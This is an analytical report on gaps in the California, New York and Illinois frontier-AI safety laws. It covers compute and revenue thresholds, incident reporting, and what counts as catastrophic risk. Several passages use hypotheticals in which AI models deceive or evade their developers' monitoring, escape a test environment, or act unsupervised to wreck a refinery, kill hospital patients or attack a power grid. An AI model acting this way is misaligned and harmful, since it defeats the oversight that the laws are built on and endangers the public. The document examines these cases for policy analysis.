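# Gaps in US State Frontier-AI Law: Which Risks and Duties the Statutes Leave Uncovered

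## The three state laws and how to test what they cover

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law aimed at the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models, usually called frontier models. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The three laws share most of their definitions nearly word for word, so they also share most of their gaps. A gap here means a risk, an actor or a duty that the statutes do not cover.

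### What a frontier model is

All three laws define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, regardless of what the model can do. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn inputs into outputs, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that shape how a model behaves. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need over 3,000 years to reach the threshold, so developers spread the work across many thousands of chips.

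A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers. A deployer, meaning a business that builds on or uses another company's model, has no duties under these laws unless its own training makes it a frontier developer.

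### Why the states moved before Congress

The leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily when California passed SB 53. In the bill's findings, the legislature said that not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient" and concluded that the state had to make reporting mandatory and standardized (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed the year before.

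Congress has passed no frontier-AI statute, nor has it stopped the states from passing their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, therefore remained a proposal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts that Newsom offered SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling", the Daily Herald reported.

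### The common design

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three acts as built on one core template. The texts support this, since the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat whole paragraphs of the California statute.

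Most of the template depends on one category of harm, catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

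The central duty requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that states how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statutes list ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which the developer judges a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company before or without public release. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, but the state enforces the framework. If a large developer breaks its own framework, it commits a violation and risks a civil penalty. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

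The second duty is to publish a transparency report. A frontier developer must do this before or when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to third parties. A smaller developer's report need only give a website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to meet its framework. It may put this information in the system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish alongside a model.

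Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The statutes list four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

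If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states give the developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless another schedule applies. The public sees neither filing, but gets an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about incidents.

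A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such statements about its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

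### The three laws side by side

Published summaries of SB 315 differ on the deadline for reporting incidents (some give 72 hours, others 15 days), the damage threshold, and which duties begin in 2027 and which in 2028. The terms in the table therefore come from each law's enacted text.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
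| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones only | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones only |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
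| Audit duty | None | None | Yearly independent audit of large frontier developers |
| Maximum civil penalty (large frontier developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency for disclosure statements |

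The signing dates come from other sources. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) gives the date for the original New York act, and the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the date for the amendment. For Illinois, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July, but WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported the signing on 6 July, with a photograph of the ceremony.

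The Illinois act has no general effective-date clause, but Latham & Watkins put its start at 1 January 2027. The transparency report and incident deadline have no dates of their own, so they begin with the act. The text also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, identifying themselves, their principal owners and their contacts. New York requires a similar filing, and in both states failure to file can cost $1,000 a day on top of the penalties in the table. Illinois's framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028. The audit is an outside check of whether the developer complies with the act and its own framework, not whether the model is safe.

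As of 4 December 2026, only SB 53 binds anyone. No fourth state appears to have enacted a comparable law since July. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in late October by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, lists the same three. Connecticut comes closest with SB 5, a broad 2026 AI law that has narrower provisions for frontier developers on internal reporting and whistleblowers. Utah's HB 286 would have used the same computing threshold and a 15-day incident deadline, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (*White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

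### Gaps by design and gaps by oversight

A gap is by design if the legislature removed a provision or declined to write one, and by oversight if the wording misses a case that the law seems meant to cover. A technical amendment can usually fix an oversight with little opposition, but closing a gap by design means renegotiating a compromise.

California's legislature deliberately left this gap for smaller companies. In the findings of SB 53, it refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and acknowledges that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

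New York's clearest gaps by design come from the amendment of its RAISE Act. As passed in June 2025, the act listed theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model among the events that could count as safety incidents. According to a summary in the National Law Review, it also barred retaliation against employees who disclosed serious risks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators replaced much of that text with California's. The act that takes effect in January has a narrower list of incidents and no whistleblower section.

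Oversights are harder to prove, but one provision of Illinois's SB 315 is hard to read as anything else. It exempts certain records from public disclosure, including reports by covered employees (those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents) "made under Section 30". But Section 30 covers how the act relates to other laws, and the employee protections are in Section 20. Read literally, the exemption protects no employee report. The act probably also contains a timing mistake. From January 2027 a large developer's transparency report must summarize assessments made under its framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. This should have little practical effect, since SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to have one.

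Some gaps could be either oversights or deliberate choices. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. In the part on reporting to the state, a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. In the part that protects whistleblowers, a theft that results in property damage also counts. This looks like an oversight, because the two definitions are otherwise almost identical and became law on the same day. However, the whistleblower part is broader throughout, applying to foundation models in general rather than only frontier models, so the drafters may have meant its definition of an incident to be broader too. New York's gap is more clearly deliberate, because lawmakers there considered a broader provision on stolen weights and replaced it. Since the same wording may be a mistake in one state and deliberate in another, the history of each provision has to be checked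 state by state.

### Six questions that decide coverage

Anyone who wants to know whether these laws reach a particular model, event or company can work through six questions in order.

1. Does the law cover the developer? This depends on computing used in training and, for most duties, on revenue.
2. Does the harm count? It must fit the definition of catastrophic risk or of a critical safety incident.
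3. What must the developer do about it? The answer lies largely in the framework that the developer wrote for itself.
4. Must the developer report it, to whom, and how fast?
5. Who verifies what the developer claims?
6. Who enforces the duty, and with what penalty?

Suppose a company with $200 million in revenue trains a frontier model, and thieves copy the weights but no one is physically harmed. SB 53 covers the company as a frontier developer, but the theft alone is not a critical safety incident because it caused no death or bodily injury, so the company has nothing to report to the state. The company also needs no framework, because its revenue is below $500 million, and no outside body has to check its security. Even if the theft had been reportable and the company had not reported it, the Attorney General could not have sought a civil penalty under the act, because those penalties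 apply only to large frontier developers.

If the company's revenue were $600 million instead, it would need a framework that covers the security of its unreleased weights, and the Attorney General could sue if it failed to follow that framework. It still would not have to report the theft.

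## Which developers and models are covered

Two thresholds determine whether the state laws cover a developer: 10^26 operations of training compute and $500 million in yearly revenue.

### The compute test

A developer can work out its training compute from its own records. Outsiders usually estimate it with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. When a model processes a token during training, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterward takes about four more operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate counts only these active parameters.

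A model with 500 billion active parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens would use about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 operations, 1 percent below the 10^26 threshold. Training it on another half a trillion tokens would take it over. Because the formula is a rule of thumb, it can't establish whether a model this close to the threshold is covered.

Another method starts from the hardware. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips that can each perform a thousand trillion operations a second, and uses about 40 percent of that capacity, the training would pass 10^26 operations in about a month.

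Operations used for later training or any other material modification also count toward the threshold, so a model can reach it in stages. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which it rewards the model for successful attempts at a task, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the model a frontier model, though neither stage would have done so alone. A model can therefore reach the threshold after its release if the developer keeps training it.

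The statutes leave some doubt about which computing counts. In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate many attempts before the developer can reward any of them, and the statutes don't say whether the computing used to generate them counts. It probably does, since they include "computing for" reinforcement learning without qualification. They don't mention failed experiments or the computing that another model uses to write training data, and those probably don't count. The computing that a finished model uses to answer questions doesn't count either, although developers can often get better results by letting a model work on a problem for longer.

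SB 53, as recorded in AGORA, covers a developer that has only begun a training run if the developer intends to use enough computing power to meet the law's threshold.

### The revenue test

None of the three laws limits the $500 million threshold to revenue from AI. A retailer with $2 billion in sales that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer from the start. The threshold also includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. The laws don't define control, so it may be hard to say whether a major investor's revenue counts.

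Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, it covers fast-growing developers late. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. Illinois's audit duty begins 90 days after that, at the end of March, according to the act published by the Illinois General Assembly.

A frontier developer below the threshold must still provide the short transparency report, report incidents and be honest in its statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also bar it from retaliating against safety staff who report certain dangers or violations. It is exempt from the framework, the internal-use summaries, the disclosure statements and the Illinois audit, so it could release a model as capable as any on the market without explaining how it decided the model was safe enough.

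Lawmakers in both California and New York moved toward this result during negotiations. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists a higher revenue threshold among the changes that narrowed SB 53 in response to its opponents. New York's RAISE Act, as passed, defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The amendment replaced this with the revenue test, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes as narrowing the group of companies with additional obligations.

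### Hard cases

A start-up that has raised $2 billion from investors and earns $50 million a year is a frontier developer if it trains a frontier model. It is almost certainly not a large frontier developer, because investment isn't revenue, unless a company with high revenue controls it. Under New York's original test, it would probably have been a large developer, since it could hardly train frontier models without spending heavily on computing.

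**None of the laws covers a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however dangerous its capabilities.** This gap will probably widen. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months, halving the computing needed to reach the same performance. If that pace held for four years, a developer could match a model trained at today's threshold with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth as many.

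A developer can distill a covered model (the teacher) by training a smaller model (the student) to imitate its outputs. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, less than a thirtieth of the threshold. The student is a new model, so the computing used to train the teacher almost certainly doesn't count toward the student's total, even if the same company made both. That company remains a frontier developer because of the teacher, but it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the student or cover the student in its framework.

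The answer is less certain if the developer makes the small model by cutting parts out of the large one and retraining the rest. That could be a "material modification" of the original, in which case the computing used to train the original would count toward the small model's total. According to Alston & Bird, New York's RAISE Act as passed covered models distilled from larger frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. The amended act published by the New York State Senate has no such rule, so the gap for distilled models in New York is deliberate.

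The statutes may impose no duties for a frontier model that one company trains and another fine-tunes. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and releases its weights, and an unrelated company then fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the model over the 10^26 threshold. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used 10^26 operations. On the most natural reading, neither is a frontier developer, so nobody owes any duties for the model.

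All three laws probably leave out companies that fine-tune other developers' models, unless those companies use more than 10^26 operations themselves. An attorney general could argue that the first company's total also counts toward the second's, because the definition refers back to a counting rule that includes the original run. Illinois's wording supports this argument better, since it doesn't mention what the person has used. But under this reading, any business that slightly adjusted an existing frontier model would also become a frontier developer, which the legislatures are unlikely to have wanted.

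**A company that buys a model.** A similar problem arises if a frontier developer sells a model's weights but not the company. The buyer hasn't trained anything, so under a literal reading of the definition it isn't a frontier developer. New York and Illinois require a large developer to renew its disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes, so the drafters evidently considered sales, but they did not extend the definition to buyers.

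None of the laws exempts foreign companies or open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it would cover a Chinese company's model once a business in New York ran a copy. SB 53 has no equivalent clause. Its definitions are broad enough to include a foreign company that offers its weights to Californians, but this reading is less secure because courts generally presume that California's statutes don't govern conduct outside the state. Collecting a penalty would be harder still if the company had no office or assets in the United States.

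The compute test may exclude such a developer anyway. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, competed with leading American systems when it was released in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for the model, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer open-weight models may be closer to it.

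A cloud provider that rents out chips isn't a frontier developer merely because a customer trains a frontier model on them. This reading is fairly secure, because the customer does the training. These laws don't require the provider to find out who its customers are or what they are building. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required operators of large computing clusters to collect information about customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model. A cloud provider that trains its own frontier models is covered for those models.

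A deployer, such as a hospital or bank that builds a service on another company's model, has no duties under the three acts, though other state laws may apply to what it does with the model. In New York and Illinois, the penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither act defines. This wording could cover a deployer or a cloud provider, but that reading would probably fail because the penalty is for a missing statement "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers.

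New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium. California and Illinois have no similar exemption, though this would matter only if a university trained a frontier model. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include only nongovernmental organizations, so neither act would cover a government laboratory that trained its own model.

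### Why outsiders often cannot tell

Developers of closed models seldom publish their training compute, parameter counts or token counts, so outsiders have to estimate the compute from guesses. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it may use a large share of the compute without changing the model's size. An estimate that could be off by a factor of two is good enough to place a model at 10^25 operations below the 10^26 threshold and one at 10^27 above it, but not to reliably place a model near the threshold.

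Under the statutes, a transparency report must list a model's languages and intended uses, but it need not state the training compute. If a company releases a model without a report, the public can't tell whether the company has broken the law or stayed below the compute threshold.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, reported soon after SB 53 became law that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26. That count is more than a year old, and developers have released several generations of models since, so the current number is very likely higher. Any updated count would still depend on estimates with the same weaknesses.

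New York's law and the version of SB 315 that Illinois General Assembly members sent on for final passage both require the state to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The lists will name companies rather than models, and they won't include smaller frontier developers. They will also omit any company that wrongly considers itself exempt, unless the state challenges it.

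### The lower threshold in Europe

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, and the European test has no revenue requirement. A start-up that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the three state laws, but in Europe it would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model.

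The European threshold is also less rigid. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark performance and number of users. The three state laws give no state official a comparable power, even over a model that has already shown dangerous capabilities.

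European Commission guidelines published in 2025 also cover companies that modify other developers' models. Such a company generally becomes responsible for the modified model if its own training used more than a third as much computing as the original's training. In the earlier example, the second company added 3 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 8 × 10^25, or 37.5 percent, so Europe would probably treat that company as the provider of a model with systemic risk, while the American laws probably hold nobody responsible.

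This flexibility makes the law somewhat less predictable. A company that trains a model with fewer than 10^25 operations can't be sure that the Commission won't designate it, because designation may depend on test results and user numbers that don't exist until after release. However, the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, which should make it easier for outsiders to find out what the law covers.

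### California's annual review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. The first report is due by 1 January 2027 and does not appear to be out yet. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) still listed which companies the law should cover among the choices California faced in implementing it.

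The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to enact them. The department is instructed to favor simple definitions that let a company know before training whether it will be covered, and that outsiders can verify. Under the current thresholds, a developer can know this in advance because it can plan its computing and look up last year's revenue, but it is hard for outsiders to verify whether the developer is covered.

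The instructions also require the department to consider how to keep "frontier model" applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which could widen the gap for smaller models. Because that standard is relative, it could justify raising the threshold above 10^26 as the leading developers use more computing. That would release older models from the law even though they would be no less dangerous than before. The instructions don't specifically require the department to consider at what point a model becomes dangerous, but it could still do so under its general duty to consider evidence relevant to the purposes of the act.

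A separate set of proposals from an expert panel convened by Newsom is unlikely to settle the matter. The recommendations listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) include no change to either threshold. One would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which would reveal more about a company's research but not necessarily whether a particular model had passed 10^26.

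### Should the law target computing, capabilities or companies?

The case for high thresholds is that they exempt companies that are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and least able to pay for compliance. Few start-ups or university groups can afford 10^26 operations, and a company with $500 million in revenue can afford a safety team. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, credits the two thresholds with giving SB 53 a "clear and narrow scope". Clear thresholds also save regulators from having to argue over whether each model is covered. However, computing power is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a worse one as training becomes more efficient. Reason Foundation also warns that a fixed threshold will miss powerful new models while still covering older, inefficient ones.

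Lowering the threshold to the European level would cover more of these models, but it would have the same weakness and bring in more small companies. The revenue test would still exempt those companies from the heaviest duties. A lower compute threshold alone would therefore mostly add basic transparency reports and incident reports from small developers. It would add frameworks only from large companies whose models were below the old threshold.

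A capability threshold would target dangerous abilities directly. For instance, a law could cover any model, whatever its size, that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that it targeted large models regardless of how risky they were, points toward this approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written after his veto, agreed that size was not enough. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), the report recommended that lawmakers also consider risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint".

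If a law covered models based on their capabilities, a developer wouldn't know whether it applied until it had trained and tested the model. Tests can also understate what a model can do, especially if the tester doesn't give the model good tools or enough time. If developers run the tests themselves, a company could escape the law by testing badly. A requirement to test every model would also burden the small companies that the thresholds were meant to spare.

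A law could avoid some of these problems by keeping the compute threshold as a default and letting officials add a smaller model on evidence of dangerous capabilities, much as the European Commission can. The state laws already use capability thresholds, but only inside large frontier developers' frameworks, which don't have to cover models trained with less than 10^26 operations.

The third option is to regulate companies instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes applying the law to developers based on characteristics such as their spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks come from what a company does across all its work, including how it secures its weights and uses models internally. Such a rule could also cover a distilled model from a leading developer, which the current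 laws miss.

The state laws already select developers partly by revenue, but revenue doesn't show what a company is building. Research spending would better identify a well-funded start-up with no products, but it would be harder to verify. Companies would have to separate AI research from their other spending, and some would have an incentive to classify it as something else. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that made a dangerous model cheaply, so it could supplement a capability test but not replace one.

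Relying more on company size could also widen the gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that follows most of the state definitions but adds a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers. A company below that threshold would have no duties as a frontier developer under the bill, even if it had trained a model well above 10^26. The state laws would at least require it to publish a basic report and tell the state about a critical safety incident.

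## Which harms count as catastrophic risk

A large frontier developer's framework only has to address catastrophic risk, so a harm outside that definition creates few duties even for a company that meets both thresholds. To count as catastrophic, a risk must meet four conditions: it is foreseeable and material, the harm is large enough, the harm results from a single incident, and the harm comes through one of three channels, meaning kinds of model behavior.

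### How likely and how large

Developers have to manage these risks before any harm occurs, but the text of SB 53 in AGORA sets no minimum probability for a "foreseeable and material" risk. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 10,000 people. The developer's lawyer could argue that the chance is too small to be material, and the state's lawyer could answer that it amounts to 10 expected deaths a year. The risk should probably count, since a law about catastrophes would do little if it excluded unlikely ones.

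The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. Storage covers harm from stolen weights, and use covers harm from the company's internal use of the model before release. The model doesn't have to be the main cause. Justine Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that New York's earlier text would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and those activities to be a "substantial factor" in it. The amended act dropped both requirements. Material contribution is probably easier to prove, though courts have had little time to interpret it.

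The harm must include more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries are enough. The two thresholds are separate, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither.

Property can be tangible or intangible, so it should include stolen money and probably trade secrets. According to Gluck, a fall in a company's share value doesn't count under the California or New York law. The text published by the New York State Senate puts this rule in a separate section headed "Loss of equity". Lost sales and wages are less certain to count, because lawyers usually distinguish such economic losses from damage to property.

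### The three channels

SB 53's weapons provision covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, whether a person such as a terrorist directs the model or the model acts on its own. It doesn't cover help with conventional explosives, however many people they could kill. The statute doesn't define expert-level assistance, which Gluck calls a relatively high standard.

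The category for models acting without meaningful human oversight covers only cyberattacks and four crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft. It leaves out arson and sabotage. Suppose an AI agent that runs a refinery deliberately wrecks it, causing $2 billion in damage but no injuries. If the agent used access the owner had given it, the act may not count as a cyberattack, and it isn't clearly any of the four crimes.

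Accidents are even harder to fit into the definition. Murder generally requires intent or extreme recklessness. An AI agent might kill 80 people by misjudging the pressure in a chemical tank. A human operator who made the same mistake would usually be guilty of manslaughter at most, and manslaughter isn't on the list. A court would need some substitute for intent to distinguish a murder from an accident, even if a lawyer argued that a model's state of mind is irrelevant because the statute refers only to "conduct". The legislature's findings mention "malfunctions" as a source of catastrophic risk, but a malfunction counts only if it fits one of the channels.

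The evasion channel depends on what it means to evade control, which SB 53 doesn't define either. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) says policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what "loss of control" means. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines it as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition still leaves unclear whether control was adequate if an agent breaks out of a test environment and engineers shut it down an hour later. Under SB 53, the agent has probably evaded control for that hour, because the statute doesn't require the evasion to last.

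### What the definition excludes

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk even if they would otherwise meet the definition.

The first exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. A harder case is a model that combines 40 published papers into one working protocol for making a pathogen. The exclusion probably doesn't apply there, because the protocol isn't public even though each fact in it is. The argument for applying it is weaker still when a model diagnoses why a particular experiment failed, because that answer isn't published anywhere.

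The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. This exempts lawful US military operations, but not operations by state police or foreign governments. The text doesn't mention federal contractors, who could argue that their work is the government's activity.

The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It would apply, for example, if a ransomware gang used a model only to translate its ransom note. The exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

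### How New York and Illinois differ

Gluck describes New York's current definition as identical to California's. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an amendment replaced the RAISE Act's original term, "critical harm", with "catastrophic risk". The amendment also roughly halved the casualty threshold, which had been at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. But it narrowed the crimes covered for unsupervised conduct. The original definition covered any crime in New York's penal law that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence, which would have included arson. Illinois closely tracks both states' definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

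The same words can still mean different things in different states, because each state has its own criminal law. In California, assault is an attempt to injure someone. In New York it generally requires an actual injury, and in Illinois making someone reasonably fear being hit is enough. These differences will rarely decide a case under these acts, since a harm this large will usually involve deaths or injuries.

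### Five cases

| Case | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property? | Single incident? | Listed channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals direct a cyberattack with AI help, causing $3 billion in losses | Depends on what the victims lost | Yes | No |
| A model that has evaded control causes three linked incidents with 40 deaths each | Only if the deaths add up | Disputed | Yes |
| A model attacks a power grid without supervision: 20 deaths, $4 billion in lost output, $30 million in damaged equipment | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
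| A political group uses AI accounts to send personalized falsehoods to 10 million voters | No | Doubtful | No |
| Thirty officials use AI to seize power without bloodshed | No | Doubtful | No |

In the cyberattack, the criminals provide meaningful human direction by choosing the targets, reviewing what the model finds and deciding when to strike, so the unsupervised-conduct channel doesn't apply. The model also does what its user wants, so it hasn't evaded the user's control. An attorney general could argue that a user who tricks a model past its safeguards has removed it from the developer's control, but the statute requires the model itself to do the evading. The criminals' involvement would not affect whether the harm counted if they had used the model to make a nerve agent instead.

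The harm may also be too small to qualify. If $800 million of the $3 billion loss is stolen money and destroyed data and the rest is lost business, the property damage may not exceed $1 billion.

How much human involvement is "meaningful" will matter more as models do more of the work. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which, by its estimate, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign. The developer of a model used this way could argue that those interventions were meaningful oversight because people made the most important decisions. The state could respond that a handful of approvals among thousands of actions isn't meaningful. It could also cite the legislature's findings, which list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the risks of malicious use and malfunction. Findings can help a court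 interpret an ambiguous phrase, but the definition would still require "no meaningful human oversight".

In practice, the gap is smaller for preventing attacks than for attacks that have already happened. A developer whose model can carry out a major cyberattack alone must address that risk in its framework, and the safeguards it adopts, such as training the model to refuse to write attack code, would often stop human-directed attacks too. But if criminals closely supervise the model and their attack succeeds, it doesn't count as a catastrophic risk that has materialized.

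Suppose a model evades control and tampers with the drug-dispensing systems of three hospital groups over three weeks, killing 40 patients at each. The total is 120, but no one event kills more than 50. Whether this counts as a catastrophic risk depends on how a court defines a single incident. The deaths are one incident if it is defined by cause, since one escaped model caused them all, but three if it is defined by effect. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought over a similar question after the 2001 attacks, and juries reached different answers under different policies. The statutes give courts even less wording to work with than those policies did. The developer would have to report the hospital deaths in any case, because a loss of control that causes death is reportable by itself.

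Harm that accumulates slowly falls more clearly outside the definition. If a model gives dangerously wrong health advice to 1 in 10,000 of its 5 million users, 500 people could suffer serious injuries over a year, about ten times the threshold. These injuries still wouldn't count, because each is a separate event and bad advice fits none of the channels in the definition.

The power-grid attack fits the unsupervised-conduct channel because the model carries out a cyberattack alone, but most of the harm may not count as damage to property or loss of it. Six days without electricity could cost a region $4 billion in output while damaging only $30 million worth of equipment. RAND warns of failures that spread across essential services and infrastructure, and most of their cost could also be lost output. The state could argue that businesses lost the use of their property, but "loss of property"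 more naturally means that the property is gone.

The death count could also change later. Officials might count 20 deaths at the time, and a subsequent statistical study might estimate that 70 more people died during the outage than normal. That estimate would exceed the threshold if a court accepted deaths that nobody could individually attribute to the outage.

A campaign to manipulate voters doesn't itself kill anyone or destroy property, and persuasion is neither a cyberattack nor one of the four listed crimes. Even if the campaign provoked riots in which 60 people died, the state would have to argue that the model's conduct amounted to murder, because incitement isn't on the list.

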